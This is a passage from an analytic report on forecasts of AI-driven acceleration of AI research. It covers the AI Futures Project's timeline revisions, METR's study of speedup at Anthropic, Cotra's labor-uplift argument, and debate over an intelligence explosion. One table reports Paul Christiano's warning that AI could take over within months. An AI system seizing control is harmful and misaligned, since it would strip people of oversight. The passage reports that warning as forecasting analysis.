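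Greenblatt is one of the few forecasters whose estimate of r changed directly. The faster algorithmic progress he saw in DeepSeek-V3 and the first reasoning models raises r from 0.79 to 0.90 in his corrected formula, under the simplest assumption about labor. This increase is probably too large if some of the extra progress came from using more chips for reinforcement learning rather than from better methods.

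At least one forecast moved later in this period. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030. At the end of that year, his median for an Automated Coder, a similar milestone, was early 2032. By then he was using a new method, the AI Futures Model, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from new evidence.

### The AI Futures Project's updates of April and August 2026

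The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in public more often than anyone else. The table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave mostly technical reasons for the change. METR had revised its tests, newly evaluated models had stayed on the faster trend, and both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He now required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three.

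The team also gave some weight to two kinds of outside evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers whom the team respected also kept predicting, in private as well as in public, that research would be automated sooner than the team expected.

The grading of *AI 2027* had a similar effect. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. In early 2026 the team estimated that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the coder's arrival in 2028. By August the team estimated 70% to 90%, which would bring it forward to between June 2027 and January 2028. These grades cannot show whether the scenario is right about the explosion itself, because its software loop becomes powerful only after the superhuman coder arrives.

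In August the forecasters also began to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple extrapolation with three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If the current uplift were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, the date would be September 2027. METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

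Nearly all of these changes concern when AI research will be automated. The few that concern the takeoff afterwards roughly offset one another. In April, Kokotajlo changed his settings to make takeoff slightly faster. In August, Lifland's higher estimate for research taste counteracted the slowdown from simulating training runs.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up AI research at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use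 of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models and so can show recent progress that outsiders cannot see.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
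|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR gave two possible interpretations of the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warned that the benchmarks in the index are increasingly saturated. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

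METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

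Outsiders cannot check the guess of 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety. That check could have been useful, because moving computation towards capabilities research can speed up progress without help from AI.

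*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which might have given it a reason to look as if it was speeding up. Its public statements had nevertheless been more cautious than METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic described a speedup that was "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public report in August, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR used the private data to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

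Anthropic uses a factor of 2 as a safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Cotra's tenfold labor uplift

The day after METR's report came out, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than a doubling of research labor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has four steps:

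- Progress in effective compute comes partly from better software and partly from larger training runs. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply the entire increase. When software supplied half of the earlier progress, software progress must triple for the total to double. When it supplied two thirds, software progress must rise 2.5-fold.
- Researchers need computation for experiments as well as labor. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which the two matter about equally, so labor has an exponent of one half and the labor uplift must be the square of the software speedup. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.
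- Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Hiring and chip purchases used to grow just fast enough to offset this at the old pace. To keep up the new pace, the uplift has to keep rising.
- After several months of fast progress, the uplift must therefore be above 4 to 9, and Cotra's rough estimate is 10.

Growth-model parameters from Davidson and Houlden illustrate the third step. Suppose software normally improves threefold a year but has improved at 2.5 times that pace for six months. It is then about 2.3 times better than it would have been. With their median β of 0.25, further progress has become about 1.23 times as hard, and squaring this raises the uplift needed to maintain the pace from 6.25 to 9.4. After a full year, the needed uplift would be about 14.

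Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because extra people partly duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Anthropic therefore probably could not have achieved the same speedup by hiring.

The result depends heavily on the size of the speedup. The table repeats the first two steps for other speedups, assuming software supplied between one half and two thirds of earlier progress.

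| AI-driven speedup of overall progress | Speedup of software progress | Labor uplift, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.05 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

If the true figure is 1.4, as METR estimated when it included all developers, researchers may be only about three times as productive. More computation for experiments would also lower the necessary uplift. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a company can give its researchers more computation without speeding up the growth of its training runs. This is the basis of Tadepalli's estimate that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. A lower elasticity of substitution would raise the necessary uplift. With equal weights and an elasticity of about 0.7, which economists have found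 in manufacturing, a 2.5-fold software speedup requires an uplift of about 11, and a threefold speedup requires about 22.

### Direct reports of labor uplift

Cotra found some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimated their uplift from internal models at about 12x. But people tend to overestimate such gains. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents' median estimate of their speedup from AI was 3x, while their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4x and 2x. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed and the same ratio applied, their 12x would correspond to a gain in value of about 6x to 8x.

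Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, every standard economic model would put the uplift for researchers above 2. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

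Outside forecasters had expected much less. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered whether AI could be as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. He thought this very unlikely in the spring of 2026, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. By August, his private estimate of the multiplier for research labor was 1.7. If Cotra's inference is even roughly right, AI's usefulness to Anthropic has exceeded the level at which Greenblatt said he would shorten his timelines.

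Researchers can get a large uplift even from agents that often fail, because they can hand the same agent many tasks at once and discard the failures. A large uplift therefore does not show that full automation is only months away. Some kinds of work may take longer than average to automate, including the most important parts of training, where METR found that AI still needed human help.

### Revisions in November 2026

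Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues said they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. They inferred a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's report. That speedup had a probability of less than 4% in their own model, and it is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

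They reached the new dates by several rough methods.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the automation levels that Anthropic reports for its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's research speedup per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of labor uplift | mid-2028 |
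| Using only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods extend a trend up to full automation, so they would give the same dates whether r was 0.8 or 1.5. The last method does affect the second term, because runs with such a large speedup tend to be those in which research taste improves quickly, which makes the loop more likely to accelerate. But what happened was so unlikely under the model that the model may be wrong about how its parts relate. The dates moved later when the team kept only runs that also had a speedup of about 1.2 in May.

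The team puts the probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%. For that to happen, AI would have to take over research in 2027 and then, within months, become better than top experts at virtually every other cognitive task. The estimate includes scenarios in which the stock of chips grows, so it is not a probability of a software-only intelligence explosion.

Others stated their revisions less precisely.

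| Person | Statement in November 2026 | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI could take over within 6 to 12 months | Risk from very rapid progress |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 | Automation and what follows |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | A SAR in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely | Automation |
| Tom Davidson | Automation much sooner, an explosion moderately more likely | Both, separately |

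Christiano gave three days of talks and an interview to Patel. Mowshowitz summarizes Christiano as expecting very rapid progress very soon and calling for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. This warning about what could happen includes no probability, so it cannot be compared with Lifland's or Davidson's figures.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought that anyone who needed METR's report to change their mind should have changed it sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he made only minor changes after the report, arguing that the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 with the release of Claude Opus 5.5, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz also worried that some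 people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility.

He has a point about timing, since METR's public figure was not much higher than Anthropic's. But forecasters had good reason to discount a company's account of itself, and they had less reason to do so once METR, an outside team, had seen the internal data. The size of the revisions is harder to justify from public evidence alone, because it depends on trusting METR's reading of data that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen.

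### Other explanations for the acceleration

One objection came from the LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. Frontier progress sped up about twofold in mid-to-late 2024, and nearly all of that came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also sped up about twofold, and Anthropic then caught up and became the frontier. Each company sped up once, so the two gains did not combine into a fourfold speedup of the frontier. Nobody had credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore asked why Anthropic's acceleration should not be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

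This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since their models had already sped up before October 2025. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the company expanded that training much later. METR also saw data on reinforcement learning inside the company and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The public cannot tell whether the redacted evidence answers the objection.

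A change in which company leads can also look like an acceleration in revenue data. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold throughout. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

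Another explanation is a single jump, which a new and larger family of models could produce without changing the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in the capabilities index between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, two months later, into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. dprkay accepts that METR's data rule out a jump alone. Mowshowitz attributes this to the unreleased models and thinks the public models by themselves could support a single jump with an unchanged trend.

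### Whether the speedup is evidence for r above 1

In the growth equation, any increase in research labor speeds up progress at first, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. A speedup while companies are still adding chips therefore does not by itself show that r is above 1.

The speedup in software progress relative to its old trend is not enough to tell whether a company will have an intelligence explosion. Suppose two companies each double their research effort every year, with labor and computation equally important and λ at 1. Ideas become harder to find faster at the second company, where β is 0.625, than at the first, where β is 0.4. On a fixed stock of chips, r would be 1.25 at the first company and 0.8 at the second. Before AI helps, software improves 5.7-fold a year at the first and threefold a year at the second, and both rates are within the range of published estimates.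 If AI then suddenly makes all the researchers nine times as fast, software progress triples at both companies. If the uplift stays at nine, progress at both falls back to 1.9 times its old pace after six months.

Part of the measured pace would also disappear if the stock of chips stopped growing. If larger training runs supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress, its current pace of 2 consists of 0.5 from training runs and 1.5 from software. Some of that 1.5 comes from growing computation for experiments, so it would fade too.

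The evidence on r has to come from how much additional research labor each improvement in AI provides. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages, and they correspond to the factors in Greenblatt's corrected formula:

| Stage of the loop | Corresponding factor | Davidson's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labor | k | Much stronger than he thought |
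| More labor produces more research effort | Labor's share, or the elasticity of substitution | Stronger, but compute bottlenecks are still plausible |
| More effort produces better AI | λ / β | A little stronger |

The first revision is the largest because a moderate rise in the capabilities index came with a big rise in labor. For the second stage, the speedup rules out only severe bottlenecks. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labor could at most double research effort, which is less than the 2.5- to 3-fold software speedup in Cotra's argument. An elasticity of about 0.7 would allow that speedup, so Anthropic could have reached its present pace and still be approaching a ceiling. Davidson had always thought bottlenecks that take effect later were the most plausible kind, and METR's results hardly affect them.

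Davidson argues that the speedup strengthens the third stage even if AI did not cause it, because if progress sped up without much more labor, research effort must have produced better AI more easily than expected. This argument holds if Anthropic's researchers found something new, but it holds less well if, as nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic was catching up with a method that OpenAI had used a year earlier. Estimates of r that draw on recent language models, such as Greenblatt's, already include the gain from that method.

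The first stage may also weaken after full automation. Until then, a better model does its existing tasks better and also takes over tasks that people used to do. The second gain can be very large near full automation, as AI removes the last human delays, but it stops when no human tasks remain. Labor could therefore have grown quickly with each recent improvement even if k will be close to 1 after full automation. METR's public data do not separate the two gains.

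Davidson concluded that the evidence favors accelerating progress but is not overwhelming, and wrote, "Still could go either way." He was less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seemed to be. He gave no new probability, so the size of his "moderate" revision is open to interpretation. Suppose a forecaster had put 30% on full automation by the end of 2028 and 58% on r being above 1, and then judged METR's results 1.5 times as likely if r is above 1 as if it is not. The 58% would rise to 67%. If the same results also doubled the probability of full automation to 60%, the product of the two probabilities would rise from 17% to 40%. Doubling the automation probability alone would raise the product to 35%.
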